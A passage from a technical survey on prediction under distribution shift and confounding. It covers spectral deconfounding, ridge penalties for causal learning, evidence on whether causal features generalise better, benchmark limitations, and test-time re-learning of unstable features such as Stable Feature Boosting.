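$$F = U\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\min(d_i, \tau)}{d_i}\right)U^\top, \qquad \tilde X = FX, \quad \tilde Y = FY.$$

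Finally, they run the lasso on $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. An older method, principal component adjustment, sets the largest singular values to zero, but this requires knowing how many confounders there are.

Their theorem covers data with at least as many inputs as samples. If $s$ of the $p$ inputs have a causal effect and there are $n$ samples, the total absolute error in the coefficients is of order

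$$s\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}},$$

the same rate that the lasso achieves without any confounding. The theorem requires that every confounder affect many inputs and that the causal signal not lie mainly in the directions that the transform shrinks. If a confounder affects a single input, its bias falls on one coefficient and the method cannot remove it. With more samples than inputs, some bias remains however much data the analyst collects. Ordinary least squares gains nothing in that case, since its solution is the same before and after the transform.

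In simulations with 200 samples, 600 inputs and six confounders, the Trim transform substantially reduced the lasso's error in estimating the coefficients. When the confounders had no effect on the target, the lasso performed about as well with the transform as without it. Ćevid and colleagues also predicted the activity of one gene from 14,712 others in 491 muscle samples. They compared the genes selected from the original data with those selected after adjusting for up to 65 measured proxies for the confounders. Averaged over 500 target genes, the selection changed less with the Trim transform than with the plain lasso, although a stable selection can still be wrong. *Spectral Deconfounding for High-Dimensional Sparse Additive Models* (2023) extends the approach to inputs with nonlinear effects.

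Ridge would do badly in the 100-input example. It multiplies the component of the regression vector along a direction with variance $v$ by $v/(v+\lambda)$, so it shrinks low-variance directions most. With $\lambda = 1$, it keeps 99 percent of the confounding bias and halves nearly all of the causal part. In Janzing's model, most of the bias lies in low-variance directions because the model has many sources with random weights, whereas under dense confounding it lies in high-variance ones. An analyst who assumes the wrong model will shrink the causal part of the coefficients more than the bias.

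Removing the bias can also make predictions worse. Ćevid and colleagues argue that causal coefficients make predictions robust to perturbations of the confounders. This can be true when a confounder's effect on the inputs or the target changes. But if these effects stay the same and the mean of $H$ shifts by $t$, the causal error in the 100-input example rises to $5 + 4t^2$, as it did with one input. The pooled error stays close to 1.04 unless $t$ is very large, because the inputs reveal almost the entire shift.

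### Protection against measurement noise

For one kind of bounded shift, ridge is exactly optimal, with no assumption about confounding. Suppose that at deployment the recorded inputs contain additional noise, for example because a hospital buys cheaper instruments. The noise has mean zero, is independent across inputs and of all other variables, and has variance at most λ in each input. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that the largest expected error is then

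$$E[(Y - X^\top b)^2] + \lambda \lVert b \rVert^2,$$

which is the ridge objective. The formula holds because noise in an input reaches the prediction multiplied by that input's coefficient. The best λ is simply the largest noise variance that the deployer wants to guard against. *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty* (2023) describes related results in which ridge protects against worst-case perturbations of the data.

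In the running example, when the additional noise has variance 2, the best coefficient is 1, which happens to be the causal coefficient. Its error at that noise level is 7, compared with 9.22 for the pooled coefficient. As the noise increases further, the best coefficient falls below 1 and approaches zero.

Measurement noise differs from greater variation in the input itself, which is the shift in the DRIG example. Greater input variation increases the error in proportion to $(1-b)^2$ rather than the $b^2$ of measurement noise, so protecting against it never moves the coefficient past 1. A deployer who expects both kinds of shift can combine ridge with anchor regression, although the two penalties interact in the intensive care data of Londschien and colleagues.

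### How strong the best penalty is

Janzing conjectured that causal learning generally needs a stronger penalty than prediction does. *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is true for ridge regression with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, as the numbers of inputs and samples grow in proportion. At deployment, an intervention sets the inputs, which leaves their distribution unchanged but makes them independent of the confounder.

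To allow for bias in any direction, they define the confounding strength as

$$\zeta = \frac{h^\top \tilde a}{\lVert \tilde a \rVert^2}.$$

This definition of $\zeta$ agrees with the earlier one when $a$ and $h$ are perpendicular, but $\zeta$ can now also be negative or greater than 1. The best causal penalty is stronger than the best penalty for prediction exactly when $\zeta$ is positive. Janzing's conjecture is therefore correct if the bias has no preferred direction. If $\zeta$ is negative, causal learning needs a weaker penalty than prediction, which may be zero or negative. If $\zeta$ is 1 or more, the best causal penalty is infinite, so a predictor that ignores the inputs does better than ridge with any finite penalty.

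With far more samples than inputs, the best penalty for prediction approaches zero, while for $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 the best causal penalty approaches

$$\lambda = \frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta}.$$

The running example fits this result. Its $\zeta$ is 2/5, which gives $\lambda = 2/3$ for an input with variance 1 and $\lambda = 2$ for an input with variance 3. Reversing the confounder's effect changes $\zeta$ to $-2$, and the same formula then gives the penalty of $-2$ found above.

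Cutting the link with a confounder is one way in which the relationship between inputs and target can change. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, derived the exact ridge error for any change in the coefficients. Let $b_0$ be the coefficients in training and $b_1$ those at deployment. The change has two parameters, the ratio of their lengths $\kappa = \lVert b_1\rVert/\lVert b_0\rVert$ and the angle $\theta$ between them. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and the λ that predicts best without a shift, the error (apart from unavoidable noise) simplifies to

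$$\lVert b_0 \rVert^2\big[\kappa^2 + (1 - 2\kappa\cos\theta)\,r\big].$$

Here $r$ is the average fraction of the coefficients that ridge retains. It rises from 0 with no data to 1 with unlimited data. More data reduce the error if $\kappa\cos\theta$ is above 1/2, increase it if $\kappa\cos\theta$ is below 1/2, and make no difference at 1/2. The position of this boundary does not depend on how noisy the data are. Nguyen and colleagues compare the sharp change to a phase transition in physics. For example, suppose all inputs have equally large effects in training, but only some keep their effects at deployment and the rest lose theirs. More data then help only if more than half of the inputs keep their effects.

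When inputs have different variances, the error can rise and fall as data accumulate, because ridge learns the effects of high-variance inputs first. If only the effects of the low-variance inputs change, more data reduce the error at first but can later increase it. If only the effects of the high-variance inputs change and the shift is strong, the error rises first and falls later.

Nguyen and colleagues found similar behaviour in transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They trained one to solve 32-input regression problems from examples in its prompt. More examples improved its predictions under weak shifts and worsened them under strong ones, which closely matched the formula.

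The threshold of 1/2 applies to an analyst who tunes λ for the training distribution. With ample data, it is best to multiply the coefficients by $\kappa\cos\theta$, so data remain useful under a strong enough penalty whenever $\kappa\cos\theta$ is positive. When deployment completely removes the link with the confounder, $\kappa\cos\theta$ equals $1-\zeta$, which corresponds to the penalty $\zeta/(1-\zeta)$ of Vankadara and colleagues.

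The best penalty is weaker when the shift is smaller. If deployment preserves a fraction $f$ of the confounding bias and the bias is perpendicular to the causal vector, then $\kappa\cos\theta = 1-(1-f)\zeta$. For $\zeta = 1/2$, the best λ is 1 if the bias disappears, 1/3 if half of it remains and 0 if nothing changes.

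## The case for using every available feature

If relationships barely change between training and deployment, the best predictor is one trained on pooled data with every feature. Some researchers think most real deployments are close enough to this case that discarding features lowers accuracy in both new and old environments. The main evidence is Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). They tested 16 tasks and found none in which a predictor restricted to causal features did better in a new environment than one trained on all features.

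### Sixteen prediction tasks

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each has a categorical outcome, such as whether a person has diabetes. Fourteen come from TableShift, a collection of tabular datasets whose test data come from a different environment than the training data. The environments are schools in one task, types of health insurance in another and racial groups in the diabetes task.

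Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by reading medical and social research and consulting a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and a reverse effect is hard to argue for. A wider set, the arguably causal features, adds those that plausibly affect the target and those with effects in both directions. Of the 25 features in the diabetes task, four are causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The arguably causal set has 17, including obesity and diet, which affect the risk of diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. Six others, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, are probably effects of diabetes.

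For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, neural networks and several methods designed for robustness. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, they also trained IRM, VREx and other causal methods. They tuned every method on held-out data from the training environments, so they chose the models without using data from the new environment.

In all 16 tasks, using all features gave the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments, within statistical error. In seven tasks, the strictly causal features contained so little information that the models essentially predicted the most common outcome for everyone. The causal features were also no more stable, as the drop in accuracy from training to new environments was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. The drop was smaller with causal features in only one task, predicting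 hospital mortality, where the causal model again predicted the most common outcome.

The theory gives the most reason to distrust features that are effects of the target. Five tasks included such features. Models trained on these features alone did no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

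The causal methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. They also tested hundreds of random subsets of features, in case they had misjudged which features were causal. Some subsets did better than the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. In that task, leaving out the skill that the question tests improved accuracy at new schools. This exception doesn't support using only causal features, because the skill clearly affects the answer.

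Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple explanation. Suppose a new environment contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with identical features have the same chance of each outcome in both environments. The best classifier in one environment is then also the best in the other. The full set of features is already stable, so leaving any out loses information without gaining stability.

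### How much the extra features add

The gain varies a lot between tasks. In Nastl and Hardt's charts, accuracy in the new environment spans only about one percentage point, around 83 percent, for predicting diabetes, but ranges from roughly 60 to 80 percent for predicting income.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give average accuracies for eight of the TableShift tasks, using the same three sets of features. These are the percentages in new environments:

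| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For boosted trees, the most accurate method, going from the causal features to all features adds 7.1 points. Almost all of this, 6.8 points, comes from widening the causal set to the arguably causal one. The remaining features add 0.3 points. For three of the other methods they slightly reduce accuracy in new environments. With the neural network, they raise accuracy in the training environments from 81.9 to 83.6 percent while lowering it by half a point in new ones, which is a small instance of the tradeoff between accuracy and stability. (Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random settings of each method instead of tuning it, so differences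 of a point or less may not mean much.)

Much of the case against causal features is therefore a case against using very few of them. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt had 7,491 features and classed five as causal: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. A patient's vital signs on arrival surely predict the risk of death better. The optimality theorem for causal predictors assumes that the inputs include every direct cause, and nobody would expect these five to do so. Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem but dispute how often its assumptions hold. They tested the predictor that an analyst could build from the causes that researchers are currently sure about.

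Kostin and colleagues divide the problem in a similar way. They argue that invariance methods lose to plain training partly because the training environments usually don't reveal which features are stable. Even when the stable features are identified correctly, they may predict weakly in the environment where someone wants to use them.

### When the hidden confounder shifts

Reddy and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which causal features would have no special advantage even if analysts could identify all the observed ones. In the food stamps task, for example, a state's economic policies may influence both household income and who receives food stamps. These policies are a hidden confounder that differs between states, so the relationship between income and food stamps also differs, even if income affects who receives food stamps in the same way everywhere.

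Pooling data from different environments can even reverse the relationship between $X$ and $Y$. Suppose a confounder $U$ is constant within each environment, with $X := U + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y := X - 2U$. Within any environment, $Y$ rises by one unit when $X$ rises by one unit. But if $U$ is one unit higher in a second environment, the average of $X$ is one unit higher there and the average of $Y$ is one unit lower. When most of the variation in $X$ lies between environments, a regression on the pooled data has a negative slope.

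Reddy and colleagues simulated a reversal of this kind, known as Simpson's paradox. Linear regression on $X$ gave a slope with the wrong sign, and IRM, VREx and group DRO behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of $X$ in each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, as inputs restored the correct slope, because these statistics help indicate the value of $U$. Adding a proxy for $U$ improved the predictions further. Computing the summary statistics requires a batch of inputs from the deployment environment, as does environment-adaptive covariate selection, one of the methods that re-learn unstable features.

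The running example shows what a proxy is worth. Take the version in which the hospitals differ in the average of the confounder $H$, and add an input $W := H + \varepsilon_W$, with noise of variance 1. $W$ is neither a cause nor an effect of $Y$. When $H$ shifts by $t$ at deployment, the errors are:

| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| Causal coefficient, $X$ | $5 + 4t^2$ |
| Pooled, using $X$ only | $3.22 + 0.44t^2$ |
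| Pooled, using $X$ and $W$: $1.8X + 0.8W$ | $2.44 + 0.16t^2$ |

The non-causal input makes the predictor both more accurate and less sensitive to the shift, so there is no trade-off. This happens because $X$ and $W$ together track $H$ more closely than $X$ does alone. But the benefit depends on what shifts. If the hospital changes how it measures $W$, adding $t$ to $W$ without changing $H$, the error of the last predictor is $2.44 + 0.64t^2$, and the predictor without $W$ is better once $t$ exceeds about 1.1.

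### Dividing up predictive information

To make the argument general, Reddy and colleagues use mutual information. $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$, and $I(A;B \mid C)$ measures the same thing for someone who already knows $C$. Let $\Phi$ be the features that a model extracts from its inputs, $\hat Y$ its prediction and $E$ the environment. Then

$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\Phi;Y \mid E) - I(\Phi;Y \mid \hat Y) + \tfrac12\big[I(\Phi;E) - I(\Phi;E \mid Y)\big] + \tfrac12\big[I(Y;E) - I(Y;E \mid \Phi)\big].$$

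The first term, which Reddy and colleagues call conditional informativeness, measures what the features reveal about the target within an environment. The second measures information in the features that the prediction does not use. The terms in brackets concern differences between environments. The last of these, $I(Y;E \mid \Phi)$, is known as concept shift and is zero if the features are stable. The formula implies that methods that remove everything that identifies the environment can make predictions less accurate, because they reduce $I(\Phi;E)$.

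Reddy and colleagues claim that the brackets cancel when a hidden confounder affects both the inputs and the target, and the inputs are either all causes or all effects of the target. Only the first two terms would then matter, and the best strategy would be to learn as much as possible within each environment.

This second result does not hold in general. It relies on two inequalities that make one bracket never positive and the other never negative. But the chain rule for mutual information makes the two brackets equal, so both inequalities can hold only if both brackets are zero. The running example is a counterexample. With many hospitals whose averages of $H$ are normally distributed with variance 1, $X$ carries about 0.85 nats of information about $Y$ in the pooled data but only 0.65 within a hospital. The rest comes from differences between hospitals, and a predictor that uses only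 relationships within hospitals loses it.

The argument for proxies still holds because it does not depend on the bracketed terms canceling. Reddy and colleagues also state that adding an informative covariate increases conditional informativeness and reduces concept shift. This claim covers only covariates that are neither causes nor effects of the target, so it excludes a symptom whose link to the disease changes between hospitals. Advocates of invariance worry most about features of this kind.

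Their tests on real tabular data are suggestive at best. They estimated four kinds of shift in eight datasets, found all four in every dataset and took this as a sign of hidden confounding, but a change in the target's own mechanism could produce the same result. For seven of the datasets, the estimates of concept shift are also implausibly high. They fall between 1.88 and 2.13, while the most anyone can learn about a yes-or-no outcome is 1 bit (0.69 in natural logarithms). In a further test, they moved from smaller to larger sets of features and checked which terms changed along with accuracy. For boosted trees, conditional informativeness and concept shift each moved in the expected direction 89 percent of the time, although the concept shift result depends on the same doubtful estimates.

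### Could the benchmarks have shown the danger?

A benchmark can reveal the danger of an unstable feature only if the feature becomes misleading in the test data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this never happens in most popular benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the concern with a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube does well on such images but can miss patients who have not yet been treated. Test images from another hospital that also X-rays patients after treatment would not expose the fault.

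According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark is a reliable test only if the correlation between the non-causal features and the target reverses in the new environment or becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

A small calculation shows how weak that is. Let the target be $Y := S + \varepsilon_Y$, where $S$ is a stable cause, and let $Z := cY + \varepsilon_Z$ be a symptom. $S$ and the noise terms have variance 1, and $c = 1$ in training. Predicting $Y$ from $S$ alone gives an error of 1 everywhere. The pooled predictor is $(S+Z)/2$, and its error is

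$$\tfrac14\big[(1-c)^2 + (2-c)^2 + 1\big].$$

| Strength of the link at deployment, $c$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the pooled predictor | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The symptom can still be worth using when its connection with the disease is half as strong. Someone who tested both predictors at $c = 0.5$ would correctly conclude that the pooled one was better there, but would learn nothing about its error at $c = -1$.

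Most analysts don't know $c$, so Salaudeen and colleagues use a test that doesn't require it. If a benchmark meets their conditions, models that rely more on the unstable correlation are more accurate in the training environments and less accurate in the new one. In many benchmarks, the two accuracies instead rise together from model to model, a pattern called accuracy on the line. The researchers prove that this pattern disappears when their conditions hold, so a benchmark that shows it doesn't meet them. They audited leading datasets and found that only a few pass. According to Stanford HAI, the audit included image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two standard collections. Similarly, in the 16 tabular tasks, the features that gave the best accuracy in training also gave the best accuracy in the new environment.

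This limits what anyone can infer from Nastl and Hardt's results, but their practical advice still applies to shifts like the ones they studied. Their environments were real states, schools and patient groups, and nobody designed them to be easy. A deployer who expects similarly mild shifts therefore has a reason to use every feature. That reason doesn't apply to a deployer who expects a pandemic or a new treatment policy, which are the kinds of events Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers look for.

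Choosing models by their accuracy in the training environments, as Nastl and Hardt did, can also hide the danger in a benchmark that contains it. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) shows that higher accuracy in the training environments can go with lower accuracy in new ones, and that choosing models this way can hide that pattern. But a deployer with no data from the new environment has to choose models the same way, so the procedure is at least realistic.

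Average accuracy can also hide failures in particular groups. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of similar examples that reverse the usual pattern, so that models that were more accurate in training are less accurate on the group. They found such groups, sometimes making up more than half of the test set. A search like this will find some such examples by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain large groups of examples with a common meaning. A predictor that uses every feature may therefore have the best average accuracy and still be the wrong choice for an identifiable group of patients.

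The pooled predictor does fail when researchers deliberately create an extreme shift. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to clinical data and reversed them in the test environment. Ordinary training then did worse than chance. Methods designed for new environments did better, but only when the artificial correlation was extreme, and they still did far worse than an ordinary model trained without that correlation.

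### Invariance that keeps information about the confounder

A predictor can sometimes use non-causal inputs and still be invariant. Go back to the original running example, in which the shift moves $X$ and leaves $H$ alone, and again add the proxy $W := H + \varepsilon_W$. For a predictor $X + cW$, the residual is

$$Y - X - cW = (2-c)H - c\,\varepsilon_W + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The shift $t$ does not appear in the residual, so for any $c$ the residual has the same distribution in every environment. The best choice is $c = 1$, which gives an error of 3 at every $t$, compared with 5 for the causal predictor. As with $X$ alone, feature selection could not have found this predictor.

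*Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for nonlinear relationships. Its notion of invariance requires the prediction error, $Y - f(X)$, to have the same distribution under every permitted shift. This does not restrict which inputs $f$ may use, and they need not be causes of $Y$.

The method builds on control functions, an older technique from econometrics. An analyst first regresses $X$ on the anchor. In the running example, the residual is $V = H + \varepsilon_X$, which is informative about the confounder. Regressing $Y$ on $X$, $V$ and $W$ then gives $X + \tfrac23 V + \tfrac23 W$, which separates the causal effect of $X$ from the confounding. At deployment the analyst does not know the shift, so cannot compute $V$. A causal predictor would use only $X$. The boosted version also uses whatever the analyst can still infer from the parts of the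 inputs that the shift does not move. Here, replacing $V$ with its best guess from $W$, which is $W/2$, gives $X + W$, the invariant predictor found above.

Gnecco and colleagues prove that the boosted control function is worst-case optimal under the shifts in their model. They also prove that the training data determine this function even when they do not determine the causal function, which is common in practice because an anchor often moves too few inputs to reveal every causal effect. They propose an algorithm, ControlTwicing, to estimate the boosted control function with flexible machine-learning methods.

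Using every feature without constraint is still better when the shift is small. The pooled predictor in this example is $1.4X + 0.8W$, and its error is $2.44 + 0.16t^2$ (coincidentally the same formula as in the earlier proxy example). This is lower than the invariant predictor's error until $|t|$ reaches about 1.87, almost twice the size of the training shifts. If the shift moves $H$ instead of $X$, the pooled predictor has lower error at every shift size, with $2.44 + 0.64t^2$ against $3 + t^2$ for the invariant predictor.

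## Keeping unstable features and re-learning them at deployment

Most of the methods so far fix the predictor before deployment. At deployment, though, the deployer often has a batch of inputs from the new environment, even if the outcomes are still unknown. In the running example, such a batch reveals the shift $t$, and the predictor $2X - t$ then has the same low error whatever $t$ is, as long as the shift acted on $X$. Eastwood and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* that deployers may often be able to avoid the tradeoff between stability and accuracy in a similar way, by keeping the unstable features and re-learning how they relate to the target in each new environment. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, needs no labels from that environment.

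### The coloured digits

The standard illustration is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which IRM did much better than ordinary training. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so even a perfect reading of the shape predicts the label only 75 percent of the time. Each digit is coloured red or green. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (Jiang and Veitch, 2022) uses a version in which colour agrees with the label in 95 percent of images in one training environment and 70 percent in the other, but in only 10 percent at test.

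An invariant predictor uses only shape, so it is right at most 75 percent of the time. Someone who knew that the colours had reversed could reverse the colour rule and be right 90 percent of the time. In that environment, the best invariant predictor is therefore 15 percentage points less accurate.

### How Stable Feature Boosting works

Let $S$ be the stable feature (shape), $U$ the unstable one (colour), and $Y$ the label, which is 0 or 1. Training provides the stable predictor $\Pr[Y=1 \mid S]$. At deployment, we observe $S$ and $U$ for many cases, but not $Y$.

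The method first gives each case a pseudo-label $\hat Y$, which equals 1 with the probability that the stable predictor assigns to class 1. It then fits a classifier that predicts the pseudo-label from $U$ alone. A classifier given both features would learn nothing from $U$, because the stable feature already determines the pseudo-label's probability.

The pseudo-labels contain errors, so the next step corrects for them. Let $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ be the fractions of true 0s and true 1s that receive the right pseudo-label. Then

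$$\Pr[Y=1 \mid U] = \frac{\Pr[\hat Y = 1 \mid U] + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

Finally, the method combines the two predictions by adding their logits, where the logit of a probability $p$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\mathrm{logit}\Pr[Y=1\mid S,U] = \mathrm{logit}\Pr[Y=1\mid S] + \mathrm{logit}\Pr[Y=1\mid U] - \mathrm{logit}\Pr[Y=1].$$

Suppose the two classes are equally common and shape indicates the correct class 75 percent of the time. The stable predictor then gives class 1 a probability of either 0.75 or 0.25. A pseudo-label drawn at random from the predicted probabilities is correct if shape is right and the draw agrees with it, or if shape is wrong and the draw disagrees with it. This has probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$, so $\epsilon_0 = \epsilon_1 = 0.625$.

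If 40 percent of the green digits at deployment receive pseudo-label 1, the corrected probability is

$$\frac{0.4 + 0.625 - 1}{0.625 + 0.625 - 1} = \frac{0.025}{0.25} = 0.1.$$

Only one green digit in ten belongs to class 1. For a green digit whose shape suggests class 1, the odds of class 1 are 3 to 1 in favour from shape and 9 to 1 against from colour. The combined odds are 3 to 1 against, a probability of 0.25, so the combined predictor correctly follows colour. Without the correction, the odds from colour would appear to be only 3 to 2 against. The predictor would then always follow shape, and its accuracy would stay at 75 percent.

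### Why the correction works

The method rests on three assumptions:

- $S$ is stable, so $\Pr[Y=1\mid S]$ is the same at deployment as in training.
- $S$ is informative, so it helps to predict $Y$ at deployment.
- $S$ and $U$ are independent given the label. Among digits with the same label, for example, shape says nothing about colour.

The pseudo-label depends only on $S$. By the independence assumption, its accuracy within each class is therefore the same for every value of $U$. Pseudo-label 1 goes to a fraction $\epsilon_1$ of the true 1s and a fraction $1-\epsilon_0$ of the true 0s, which gives

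$$\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid U] = \epsilon_1 \Pr[Y=1\mid U] + (1-\epsilon_0)\big(1-\Pr[Y=1\mid U]\big).$$

Solving for $\Pr[Y=1\mid U]$ gives the correction, which divides by $\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1$. Eastwood and colleagues prove that this quantity is positive exactly when $S$ is informative. The rule for combining predictions follows from Bayes' rule. When two pieces of evidence are independent given the label, the combined odds are the product of the odds given each piece, divided by the base-rate odds because the product counts them twice.

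Because the predictor is stable, the deployer can compute the accuracies $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ from unlabelled cases. If $p$ is the stable predictor's probability for class 1, then $\epsilon_1 = E[p^2]/E[p]$. The same formula with $1-p$ in place of $p$ gives $\epsilon_0$.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled data, the method converges to the best possible classifier based on $S$ and $U$ in the new environment. This holds even if the stable predictor is only slightly better than chance, although a weak predictor requires more data. In the digits example, the correction multiplies sampling errors by $1/0.25 = 4$. Estimating the colour probability as precisely as with true labels then takes about nine times as many cases.

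Independence is the hardest assumption to check. Suppose $S$ and $U$ are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. If the label is 1 exactly when both are 1, then $U=1$ makes class 1 more likely. If the label is 1 exactly when $S=1$ and $U=0$, then $U=1$ rules out class 1. The inputs and the stable predictor are the same in both cases, so no method that relies on them alone can determine which relationship holds.

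The stable predictor's probabilities must also be accurate. Suppose it reports 0.9 and 0.1 in the digits example when the right values are 0.75 and 0.25. The computed accuracies rise to 0.82, the pseudo-label rate among green digits falls to 0.34, and the corrected probability is 0.25 instead of 0.1. Colour then gives odds of 3 to 1 against class 1, while shape appears to give 9 to 1 in favour. The final prediction therefore always matches the one from shape alone, so overconfidence removes the whole gain from using colour.

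### What the 2023 experiments found

On Colored MNIST, the pooled predictor was 27.9 percent accurate in the test environment and IRM was 69.7 percent accurate. Stable Feature Boosting reached 88.1 percent, close to the 89.9 percent of an oracle model trained on labelled test data. Uncorrected pseudo-labels raised the stable predictor's accuracy only from 70.6 to 78.0 percent. Adding the correction raised it to 83.4 percent, and also recalibrating the stable predictor's probabilities raised it to 84.9 percent. Repeating the procedure five times, with the improved predictions as new pseudo-labels, gave 88.7 percent.

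Eastwood and colleagues also varied how often colour agreed with the label at test time. The middle column below shows ordinary self-training, in which the IRM model updates all its layers to fit its own predictions.

| Colour agrees with label | IRM | IRM with self-training | Stable Feature Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 90% | 70.3 | 89.4 | 90.5 |
| 70% | 70.2 | 68.7 | 71.0 |
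| 50% | 69.9 | 63.5 | 69.2 |
| 30% | 69.7 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| 10% | 69.6 | 87.2 | 88.7 |
| 0% | 69.4 | 98.2 | 98.9 |

Self-training did well when colour was a strong clue in either direction, but it lost six points when colour was uninformative, while Stable Feature Boosting lost less than one. Self-training a pooled model made it worse, because a model that relies on colour generates pseudo-labels that follow colour. When colours were fully reversed, its accuracy fell from 7.6 percent to zero. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that two popular methods of averaging predictions remain vulnerable to this problem when the predictions share the same bias.

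However, Eastwood and colleagues used labelled test data to choose the training settings on Colored MNIST, which they call far from ideal but hard to avoid on this dataset. The adaptation itself used no test labels.

They also ran two simulations in which the stable feature was right 75 percent of the time and the best predictor using both features was right 90 percent of the time. In the simulation that satisfied the method's assumptions, the method reached 89.2 percent accuracy, compared with 74.9 for IRM and 9.9 for pooling. The other violated the independence assumption because the stable input directly affected the unstable one, but the method still reached 88.6 percent.

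This second result is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. In that simulation, whether the two inputs are equal is a clue to the label, and this clue is independent of the stable input given the label. A network that receives both inputs can compute it, so the features it learns can satisfy the assumption even though the raw inputs do not. The network must have learned something like this, because adding separate logits for the raw inputs could not exceed 82.5 percent.

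The gains on real images were smaller. PACS contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and each style serves in turn as the new environment. Adaptation raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 points in every style, for example from 69.7 to 71.8 percent on sketches. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumour tissue in images from a new hospital, there was no clear gain: pooling and IRM both reached 90.2 percent, and Stable Feature Boosting reached 90.3. Eastwood and colleagues expect their method to help only where enforcing stability also helps, and here IRM had no advantage over pooling.

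### Later versions

*Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024) applied the same pseudo-label correction to neural networks that classify graphs. Other researchers have tried to relax the assumptions, especially the one about stability.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, object that the stable predictor is no longer stable when class frequencies change. Suppose class 1 falls from half of all digits to a fifth, while shape still matches the label 75 percent of the time in each class. When the shape suggests class 1, the probability of class 1 is now only 0.43, but the stable predictor still outputs 0.75. Using the predictor's pseudo-labels, the deployer would estimate that class 1 makes up 42.5 percent of cases instead of 20 percent.

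Li and colleagues' method learns how common each class is instead of treating this as fixed. It also trains a separate predictor for each training environment and uses the unstable features to judge which environments the new one resembles. This can help when the stable features are too weak to provide useful pseudo-labels. But a weighted average of these predictors always lies between them, so this step alone can't learn a reversal that never occurred in training. Li and colleagues report higher accuracy than invariance methods and earlier methods that use unstable features.

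*Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment* (2023) proposed a different approach for medical imaging, called CoPA, which applies when the training data include the variable behind the instability. That variable might be the type of scanner, if some hospitals send their sickest patients to one machine. CoPA assumes that patients with the same diagnosis and scanner produce similar images at every hospital, and that only the rate of disease among each scanner's patients changes. To adapt to a new hospital, CoPA needs only that rate, which it estimates from records of diagnoses and scanners.

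*Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for those records. Its method, generalized prevalence adjustment (GPA), starts from a guess at the rate, uses it to compute each patient's probability of disease, takes the average of those probabilities as the next guess, and repeats. For the green digits above, a first guess of 0.5 leads to 0.40, 0.33, 0.28 and eventually 0.1. The first update equals the uncorrected pseudo-label rate, and the limit equals Eastwood and colleagues' corrected value. Unlike Stable Feature Boosting, GPA allows the overall rate of disease to change, but it too needs accurate probabilities.

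### Deciding when to trust a proxy

All these methods need some relationship with the target to stay fixed. If the target has an unobserved cause whose distribution shifts, there may be no stable set of inputs to generate pseudo-labels from. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) addresses this case by keeping an input when it seems to be a reliable proxy for the unobserved cause and dropping it otherwise.

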